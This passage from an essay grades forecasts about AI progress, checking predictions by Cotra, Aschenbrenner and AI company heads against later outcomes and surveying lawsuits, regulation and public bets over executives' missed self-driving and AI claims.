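She also gave probabilities for dramatic outcomes, writing in Planned Obsolescence in January that there was a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems. Scoring such forecasts will show little, since nearly everyone expects these things not to happen. But the probabilities make clear that she wasn't predicting them for 2026, whereas many readers mistook the date in *AI 2027* for a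 prediction.

### Situational Awareness, graded by other people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Outsiders have since drawn up several scorecards of its predictions. After a year, Nathan Delisle checked the prediction that computing power and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of three), or about a factor of ten together. Delisle found that the evidence roughly supported this pace, though individual models were up to a factor of three above or below the predicted trend.

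Jamie Harris reviewed the essay's claims more broadly in March 2026. He found that AI revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched, with the most generous count putting it at $60 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so whether the forecast failed now depends on whether it was about one company or the whole industry.

A third scorecard, from mid-2026, rated three of eight claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The claim marked wrong was that open models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. Open models were then three to six months behind the best models. A reader objected that investors were still paying enormous sums for the leading companies, so their lead must be worth something. The grader conceded that whether open models fade and whether secrecy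 gives a lasting advantage are separate questions, and that the essay was clearly wrong only about the first.

So outside graders also have to interpret vague claims, and this one had an interest of his own because he runs a website that tracks the verdicts. But he graded each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it and wrote down in advance what would change each verdict, and self-graders could do the same. For example, the verdict on the claim about open models returns to "open" if the gap widens beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

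None of the graders can easily score Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, he can fairly reply that it was plausible even though it didn't happen.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some people would say that grading scenarios misses their purpose. Armed forces rehearse an invasion of Taiwan without predicting one, and nobody considers the exercise a failure if no invasion happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this comparison themselves. They argue that working out a complete scenario makes people notice questions they would otherwise have missed, such as what a government would do on learning that a rival had stolen a powerful model. On this view, a scenario with a 5% chance of coming true could be the most valuable one to study if it would be a disaster.

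The argument is sound but limited. Planners still need probabilities to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as they did with Kahn's, and an exercise built on an impossible chain of events can teach the wrong lessons. The argument also defends *AI 2027* less well than it defended Kahn, because *AI 2027* asked readers to judge it on accuracy.

Anyone who thinks scenarios are for planning should also want to check whether they helped anyone plan. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a sceptical reader argued that outsiders' forecasts can't make an AI company do anything, and another reader replied that the authors had talked to members of Congress. Neither could point to a decision that had changed. People who run tabletop exercises could easily collect that evidence by asking officials before and after a session what they would do in a given case, then asking a year later whether they had done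 anything about it.

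## What AI executives predicted and what happened

Cotra and the AI Futures Project wrote their forecasts down in one place, so readers knew which predictions to grade. The heads of AI companies mostly make predictions in interviews, speeches and posts on X, so other people have to collect them. These executives see new models months before the public does, which should make them better informed, but they also raise money from investors who hope the predictions are true.

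### Fourteen predictions

The table covers Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed. At the end of 2025 an owner reported crossing the country without taking over, but he sat at the wheel |
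| Musk, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis, "next year for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed. Tesla opened a small service in 2025, with employees in the cars |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI is "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed on any broad definition |
| Musk, January 2026 | The same, perhaps in 2026 and no later than 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs that can think read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Happened, arguably by 2023 |
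| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence is "possible" in "a few thousand days" | Unclear | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Depends on the definition |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights "likely" arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Happened |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Not yet on his full definition |
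| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Meta's Llama models become the most advanced in the industry from 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI assistant reaches more than a billion people | End of 2025 | Happened, by Meta's own count of monthly users |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably", AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Depends on the definition |
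| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI is "probably" three to five years away | January 2030 | Open |

### Musk's deadlines

Musk's predictions about cars are the easiest to grade because he hardly hedged them. On a call with reporters in October 2016, he said he felt "pretty good" about a Tesla driving to New York with nobody touching the controls or even plugging in the charger. In February 2018 he told investors that he had been wrong. He said Tesla could have made the trip, but only by gaming the test with software written specially for that route. He deserves credit for admitting this, since a filmed drive would have technically fulfilled his prediction while misleading people about how the cars drove elsewhere.

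Elon Musk said Tesla would "for sure" have a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. By then Tesla had sold over a million cars that it said could become driverless with new software or a new computer, but none of them could drive without a person supervising. If "for sure" means 99%, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

Musk hedged more about machine intelligence, saying "probably" in 2024. If that meant 60%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. Twenty-two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he postponed the date by one or two years. Postponing a date doesn't imply bad faith, but Musk has never defined "smarter". After AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, someone judging by mathematics could say that his new prediction had already come true, while someone who required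 a machine better than the best person at everything would say it hadn't.

### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 when AI would be writing 90% of code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, according to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. He was explaining that programmers would stay useful for a while because they would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

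Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as writing it. About seven months later, Redwood Research, a group that studies risks from AI, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It considered only Anthropic's code, a reading that favors Amodei. The next table combines Redwood's estimates with later figures.

| Whose code, and what counts | October 2025 | 2026 |
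|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic teams, code merged into a shared codebase | About 90% | Up to 100% for individual engineers |
| All of Anthropic, merged code | About 50% | Over 80% in May |
| All of Anthropic, any useful code, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | No figure |
| Most other businesses | No figure | 20–40% in January |

At the deadline, the prediction was roughly true of a minority of teams at one AI company. It was false of the company as a whole, unless throwaway scripts count, and very far from true of programmers in general. Redwood Research thinks most people would have understood "code" to mean merged code, which is the easiest kind to count.

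The figures for 2026 don't quite agree. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70–90% in the same article. By May, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder gave the same figure in its article but "over 90%" in its headline. If the rise continued, Anthropic probably passed 90% by September 2026, a year after the deadline, but there is no sign that most other companies did.

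Amodei's critics have sometimes used poor evidence too. They often cite a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. He made it in April 2025, a month after the prediction, so it can't show what was true in September. People also misreport deadlines. Fortune (2026), which reported the 20–40% figure for other businesses, gave the prediction as "six to nine months". That would have moved the deadline from September to December 2025, when AI was writing much closer to 90% of Anthropic's code.

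Scoring a prediction requires a probability, and Amodei gave none for this one. Redwood Research assumes that someone who says "three to six months" has a median of about four and a half months and sees about a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. The auditor had expected the prediction to fail and estimated that he had won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. One bit means that he had given the actual outcome twice the probability that Amodei had. He expected reaching 90% to take nine to fifteen months in total, but the company-wide figure was "over 80%" after fourteen months, so he too may have been slightly early.

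A high percentage of AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean that engineers are much more productive. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day while an AI adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have made, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's own work goes no faster. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI really wrote 90% of the company's code. A reader thought a fourfold gain more likely, arguing that good companies don't let people merge worthless code. By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2024, but The Decoder called the real gain in productivity unclear.

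Amodei judged his own prediction generously. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, though only the top of that range matched the 90% he had predicted. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Redwood Research was more concerned that he had failed to correct the record than that his forecast had been optimistic.

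His next prediction about programming, reported by Nolan, will soon reach its deadline. In January 2026 he thought AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. People will again be able to dispute the result, because "might" and "most" are vague and it is unclear whose engineers he meant.

### Wording that cannot fail

Amodei's prediction about code could be proved wrong because it gave a number and a date. In his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he defined "powerful AI" in some detail, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting weeks. But he wrote only that it "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Taken literally, only the arrival of powerful AI in 2025 could have contradicted him. His statement was consistent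 with either a 5% or a 60% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026.

In March 2025 Amodei and Anthropic made more definite predictions. Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. A few days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was 70 or 80% confident that such models were two, three or "maybe four" years away. He also pictured people laughing at him for ten years if progress stopped. Taking his confidence as 75%, he will get a Brier score of 0.06 if such models exist by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't. Anthropic's date is close and looks doubtful, because AI can't yet do everything that a remote worker does, though it has solved mathematical problems that no human expert had solved.

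Altman's phrase "a few thousand days", published on 23 September 2024, is harder to turn into a deadline. Two thousand days from then end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038, and he added that it might take longer. His January 2025 remark about agents has a clear deadline, but he hedged it with "may" and combined two claims. The first, that agents would join the workforce, came true in some sense, since many programmers handed work to AI agents during 2025. Whether agents also "materially" changed what companies produced depends on the company, because their effect was very different at an AI developer than at an ordinary business.

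In April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half" of the development work at Meta. If the share turned out to be 30%, he could point out that he had said "maybe", and only Meta has the data to calculate the share.

In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. In March he said many of the necessary abilities would start to appear over the next five to ten years. The two ranges barely overlap, though he may have been describing different stages. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive abilities people have would exist by the end of the decade. That forecast has a date and a probability, but a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not it comes true.

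Most of these hedges are probably sincere, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but they also protect the speaker. Audiences remember the date, and if it passes, the speaker can point out that they only said "could". Journalists make this worse by leaving out the hedge. Redwood Research notes that many people think Amodei promised that AI would write essentially all code within twelve months, when he had said that it "may".

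An executive can be uncertain and still make a forecast that others can score, without using more words than "a few thousand days, but it may take longer". In 2011, Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It did not exist by 2018, so his 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. His 50% forecast can be scored in two years.

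### A company that marks its own target

OpenAI has made two predictions that name a month. In October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the second goal as an AI that can handle entire research projects by itself. Altman added on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that AI runs on) and that OpenAI might "totally fail".

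These are targets as well as forecasts. Altman called them the core thrust of OpenAI's research, so the company, unlike an outside forecaster, could work to make them come true. It could also decide what counted as meeting them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared the first target met "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It didn't mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result itself.

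The definition leaves much to the grader's judgment. A system that "can carry out" a task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in five, and "under human direction" might mean one instruction at the start or a correction every hour. OpenAI disclosed that in the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the definition, since real interns need help too. But eight hours is only one working day, and the definition refers to a few days.

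OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Research tasks handed to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

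Outsiders can use these numbers to apply their own definition of an intern. OpenAI's agents qualified if an intern may ask for help and sometimes fail. But if an intern has to succeed unaided at least half the time, the agents fell short in October even on tasks of two to four hours, a month after the company declared the target met. Readers can also compare future reports with these figures, and OpenAI will find it awkward to stop discussing the 46% figure if it stops rising.

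Outsiders can't check how OpenAI arrived at the figures. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If a third of the tasks were unclear and all of those had failed, a reported success rate of 45% would really be 30%. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison and warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If agents consistently succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from 20% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

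OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its own staff. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Those interviewed still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas that OpenAI had sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. These answers suggest that the agents are very useful, but an agent can be very useful without meeting the definition of an intern.

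A company has reasons to announce that it met a public goal, but success at automating AI research also alarms people, which can lead to regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers at the same time and called for mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. By the company's own measurements, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although the index relies partly on Claude's ratings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. One evaluator, METR, has already examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of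 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance explained most of this.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know that someone without a stake in the answer saw the evidence, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

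OpenAI has until March 2028 to improve on its first attempt. It describes the automated researcher as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but it doesn't specify a success rate or how long the tasks should be. It could choose the test projects now, state how many the system must finish and with how much help, and ask outside researchers to judge the results. If it waits until 2028 to define the automated researcher, it will already know which definitions its system can meet.

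### Predictions that proved too cautious

The AI executives remembered for predicting too much too soon have also predicted some advances too late. In the 2021 essay where Altman predicted that AI would give legal and medical advice within five years, he expected machines to do assembly-line work within a decade. He expected them to make "new scientific discoveries" in the decades after that, so in 2031 at the earliest. He got the order wrong, since AI made important mathematical discoveries in 2026 and general-purpose robots have yet to take over assembly lines. By June 2025 he had corrected the date, saying that systems able to find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026.

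Revenue surprised the companies as much as it did outside forecasters. In February 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's most optimistic revenue projection for 2027 was $34.5 billion. By September 2026, the company's annualized revenue was already about $65 billion.

Hassabis's claim that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem also looks more accurate than most experts' forecasts, although OpenAI solved it. As with Amodei's prediction about code, whether he was right depends on whose work counts. Hassabis was right that AI was close to a solution, but wrong if he meant that DeepMind would be the first to find one.

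Technology executives can be sceptics too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. LeCun could reply that a correct answer in words doesn't prove that a model understands why the object moves, but that would make his prediction as hard to test as any of Altman's.

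Amodei judged his own record mildly in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction that code took. A two-year margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade of progress, but it is too wide to be a useful test of a forecast of three to six months.

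### How remembered misses mislead

Several websites collect failed predictions about AI. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44, made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Musk made six of them, and Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg, Simon, Minsky and Kurzweil made two each.

Such a list can't show how accurate anyone is, because it includes only failed predictions. Suppose one executive makes sixty dated predictions and gets six wrong, while another makes two and gets both wrong. The first appears on the list three times as often, although 90% of his predictions came true and none of the second executive's did. Musk's six entries partly reflect how often he makes dated predictions, though he may well deserve his place at the top.

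The list also makes forecasters look more optimistic than they are. Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic, but Keenable includes only predictions whose deadlines have passed, which leaves out most pessimists, as with the failed dates for human-level AI. Keenable also includes a forecast by Legg and grades it on the early end of his range, while acknowledging that he gave probabilities. Legg gave that date only a 10% chance, so missing it doesn't count against him.

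The fourteen predictions in the first table have a milder version of the same fault, since people remember them for being bold, famous or wrong. It would be fairer to choose a speech before knowing how its predictions turned out, and then grade all of them. Amodei made at least four at the Council on Foreign Relations that evening:

- Anthropic's models "may" reach the company's next danger level in 2025, at which they could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards for that level two months later, as a precaution.
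- AI would write 90% of code within six months. It didn't, on most readings.
- AI "may" write essentially all code within twelve months. It didn't, but "may" allowed for that.
- Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within about four years, with 70 or 80% confidence. This is still open.

Critics have focused on the 90% prediction, the only one of the four that gave a number, set a deadline within the year and did not use the word "may". Redwood Research worried that audits like its own would discourage executives from making such predictions. It offered to make a special effort to praise executives who made clear short-term forecasts and admitted when they were wrong.

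## What follows when an executive's prediction fails

Redwood Research could only praise or criticise the executives whose forecasts it checked, but courts and regulators can make companies pay. Musk's missed deadlines for self-driving cars are the best test so far of whether they will. Tesla's investors have mostly lost in court, and its customers are still fighting over whether they can sue as a group.

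### The 1995 safe harbour

In 1995 the US Congress gave companies a "safe harbour", a defence against some private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. It covers "forward-looking statements", which include revenue projections and plans for future products. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company can escape liability in any of three ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" that named important reasons why events might differ.
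- The statement wasn't important enough to matter to investors.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading.

Since one of these is enough, the text seems to protect even an executive who knows a forecast is false, as long as the warnings are good. The congressional report on the law supports that reading. In a passage quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it tells judges to examine the warnings and ignore the speaker's state of mind.

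In a speech, an executive can leave the detailed warnings to a written document and say only that the prediction is forward-looking, that results may differ, and that the document explains why. Listeners hear a confident date, but few of them will open the filing that gives the reasons for doubt. The statute also creates no duty to update a forecast, so it doesn't require an executive who privately gives up on a date to say so.

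The safe harbour applies only to private suits under federal securities law, so it doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from suing or give companies a defence against customers who sue under state law. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Altman and Amodei made most of their best-known predictions, so they couldn't have relied on it. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that private companies can use an older, court-made defence called "bespeaks caution", which generally requires adequate warnings and no intent to deceive. Private companies are also harder to sue in practice, because only people who bought or sold securities can bring a private suit for securities fraud, and a private company has far fewer of them.

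The safe harbour also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), which now matters for AI companies. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, set out in June 2026 to raise $75 billion, according to Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed for an offering in October and that the filing's 90 pages on risks include "existential risk to humanity". After listing, a company files regular reports and can use the safe harbour for later statements. Going public would therefore give Amodei's future forecasts more protection than his earlier ones had, and lawyers could draw the necessary warnings from those 90 pages.

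### Tesla's investors

Tesla first won with the safe harbour defence in a case over a production target. Musk had said in 2017 that the company would be able to make 5,000 cars a week, and it fell short. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the appeal court ruled in 2021 that the safe harbour covered the goal. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the judges didn't think internal disagreement was enough to show fraud.

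A second group of investors, led by two public employees' funds, sued over what Musk and Tesla had said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. The district judge dismissed the case in September 2024. She ruled that the safe harbour protected the predicted dates as forward-looking statements, and that much of the rest was "puffery", praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), a law firm's newsletter that also covers the Tesla ruling, gives "superhuman" and "absurdly safe" as examples.

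The table sets these statements beside two from a separate suit by Tesla's customers.

| What Musk or Tesla said | Who sued | What judges decided |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving would be "superhuman" or "absurdly safe" | Investors | Puffery |
| Safety "bears out in the statistics" | Investors | Specific enough to count, but the investors hadn't shown it was false |
| Full autonomy by a given date | Investors | Safe harbour in 2024; on appeal, opinion or not shown to be false |
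| Cars already have the hardware for full self-driving | Customers | Group claim allowed in 2025 and blocked in 2026; no ruling on whether it was true |
| A Tesla will drive itself across the country by the end of 2017 | Customers | Claim survived an early challenge, but the judge refused to let buyers bring it as a group |

The puffery rule gives executives a reason to avoid testable claims, which is the opposite of a scoring rule's incentive. A court can test a published accident rate but not the word "superhuman". In a ruling on Meta the same day, the same court looked for a "specific and testable characteristic" before it would let investors sue over a claim. The news site Electrek pointed out that Tesla's win could hurt its reputation, since a judge had now agreed that some of its statements were mere puffing. The harm was probably small, because few customers read such rulings.

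In December 2025 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), in a ruling that isn't binding precedent. They found that at least four of the eight statements about dates were plainly opinions. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an opinion is generally fraudulent only if the speaker doesn't believe it or if it misleads people about the facts behind it. The investors hadn't given specific facts showing that Musk disbelieved his dates, and Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned made deliberate deception look less likely. The judges therefore didn't rely on the safe harbour. They refused to rehear the case, as *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

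The investors' best evidence came from Tesla's contacts with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to a department memo about a call in March 2021, a Tesla engineer said that a Musk tweet did not match "engineering reality". The memo also recorded that the cars could not reach higher levels of automation until drivers had to intervene only once in one or two million miles. The judges replied that these communications couldn't show that Musk's earlier statements were false when he made them, and that Tesla had never told the regulator his dates were impossible. The company had said he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

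That is a fair legal answer, but it leaves investors in a difficult position. They need specific facts about what an executive believed to get past the first stage of a case, but they usually can't demand the company's internal documents until after that stage.

Another investor suit, over Tesla's robotaxis, is in a Texas court and covers people who held shares between April 2023 and June 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Musk Sued by Shareholders Over Robotaxi Claims* (2025). In April 2026 Tesla asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*). General Motors investors also sued, over claims about how advanced and safe its Cruise cars were. A Michigan judge dismissed what was left of their case against the company and its officers, according to GM's own lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins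 Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026).

### What the car buyers saw

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in 2017 for two packages of driving software. He says he relied on statements that the car already had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Californian buyers sue together over the hardware statement but not the one about the cross-country drive.

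She treated the two claims differently because of how many buyers were likely to have seen them, not because one was a fact and the other a forecast. The hardware claim was on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024, and Tesla sells its cars directly and hardly advertises, so she inferred that nearly everyone who paid for the software had read it. She found only four occasions when Musk promised the cross-country drive. He has more than 200 million followers, but his 2017 tweet about it drew about 300 reactions and the 2019 one about 2,300. A forecast that is well known among people who follow AI may therefore have reached few of the product's buyers.

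On 16 October 2026 appeal judges threw out Judge Lin's order allowing class actions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that they found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. Buyers may not all have seen the same claims. By Tesla's own count, more than 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the page on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Judge Lin had answered, correctly, that most visitors weren't shopping for the software. The case continues, and nobody has ruled on whether Tesla misled LoSavio. But few people will hire a lawyer on their own to recover $8,000, so the procedural ruling may matter more than a ruling on the facts would have.

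Regulators have had more effect on Tesla's wording. In December 2025, California threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars after an administrative judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. Tesla then changed its marketing. In October 2026, it dropped its "self-driving" branding in Europe to satisfy regulators there, according to Claims Journal.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million, the largest sum in any of these cases. The verdict had nothing to do with a forecast. Tesla said it would appeal.

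### False claims about the present

Regulators call it "AI washing" when a company exaggerates the AI it already has. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming uses of AI they couldn't back up. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, acted against DoNotPay because the company had never tested its "robot lawyer" against a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

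In 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by saying that AI completed its users' purchases. The SEC says contract workers completed nearly all of them by hand. Nate was a private company, so staying private doesn't protect a founder from a fraud charge. A claim about the present can also leave investigators a lot of evidence, as an earlier case shows. The SEC says the head of Kubient, an advertising company, fabricated reports of AI product tests that never took place. According to Goodwin, the company raised $33 million in share offerings in which it promoted the product and reported false revenue.

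In all these cases the evidence already existed when the company made the claim. An investigator can count how many purchases the software completed, but can't look up in 2019 how many robotaxis there will be in 2020. Musk's own record fits this pattern. In 2018 he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued over that claim about the present, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. (A jury later cleared both in the investors' own suit.)

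The distinction between a claim about the present and a prediction is not always clear. Tesla's hardware claim was in the present tense, but nobody could be sure that the cameras and computer were good enough until someone had written software that drove the car without help. Musk later told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers of some customers who had bought the package, which he called "painful and difficult". Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" was also about the present, but only later events can show whether the company knew how.

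### Bets that nobody takes

People who can't sue an executive over a prediction can still offer to bet against it. In May 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't accept. Marcus had listed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Musk would have won if AI could do three of them by 2029.

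When Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not accept that bet either, and he would have lost it on any broad definition of "smarter".

Musk could have believed his prediction and still refused the bet. If he thought it 60% likely, an even bet of $1 million would have gained him $200,000 on average, about a millionth of his fortune at the time. To take the bet, he would have had to agree on a definition of "smarter" and risk a headline about losing to a critic. Marcus had less to lose by offering, since the challenge got attention whether or not Musk replied. There was no such imbalance between Kurzweil and Kapor, and they settled most of their rules in advance.

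Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a bet with Gary Marcus after leaving the company. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage would break even on average if AI's chance of success were 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. He may have valued the publicity or the causes more than the money, but readers still learn more from these odds than they would if he had only said "probably".

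Executives have large stakes in their companies' shares. They gain when other people believe a prediction, which can happen years before anyone knows whether it was right. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk that includes a target of a million robotaxis in commercial operation. Although the plan gives him a strong reason to build them, it gives him no reason to be careful when predicting how soon they will be running.

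### Whether a bad record costs anything

Scorecards could work as a sanction if investors and journalists used them. Examples include Keenable's list of missed deadlines and Wikipedia's list of Musk's predictions about self-driving Teslas. These lists are useful for finding a quotation and its date, but an executive can fairly dismiss one that records only misses.

Investors use track records in at least one setting. The accounting researchers Amy Hutton and Phillip Stocken found that share prices react more strongly to a company's earnings forecast when its earlier ones were accurate. But investors can check an earnings forecast within a year or so, when the company reports its actual earnings. They can check a dozen such forecasts before the date Hassabis predicted for AGI.

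Tesla's share price shows little sign that investors punished Musk for his failed prediction. It rose more than eightfold in 2020, the year by which he had promised a million robotaxis. The company was also becoming profitable and joining a major share index, so the rise doesn't show that investors ignored the miss, and they may have discounted the promise from the start. In October 2024, the shares fell by about 9% the day after Musk presented a new robotaxi with few details and another set of dates, so investors don't accept everything he says. Neither case isolates the effect of his credibility from that of other news about Tesla.

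There is even less evidence about the press. Journalists still report Musk's new deadlines, though they often mention the ones he has missed. They also left out Amodei's qualification about Anthropic's code.

### The case for and against penalties

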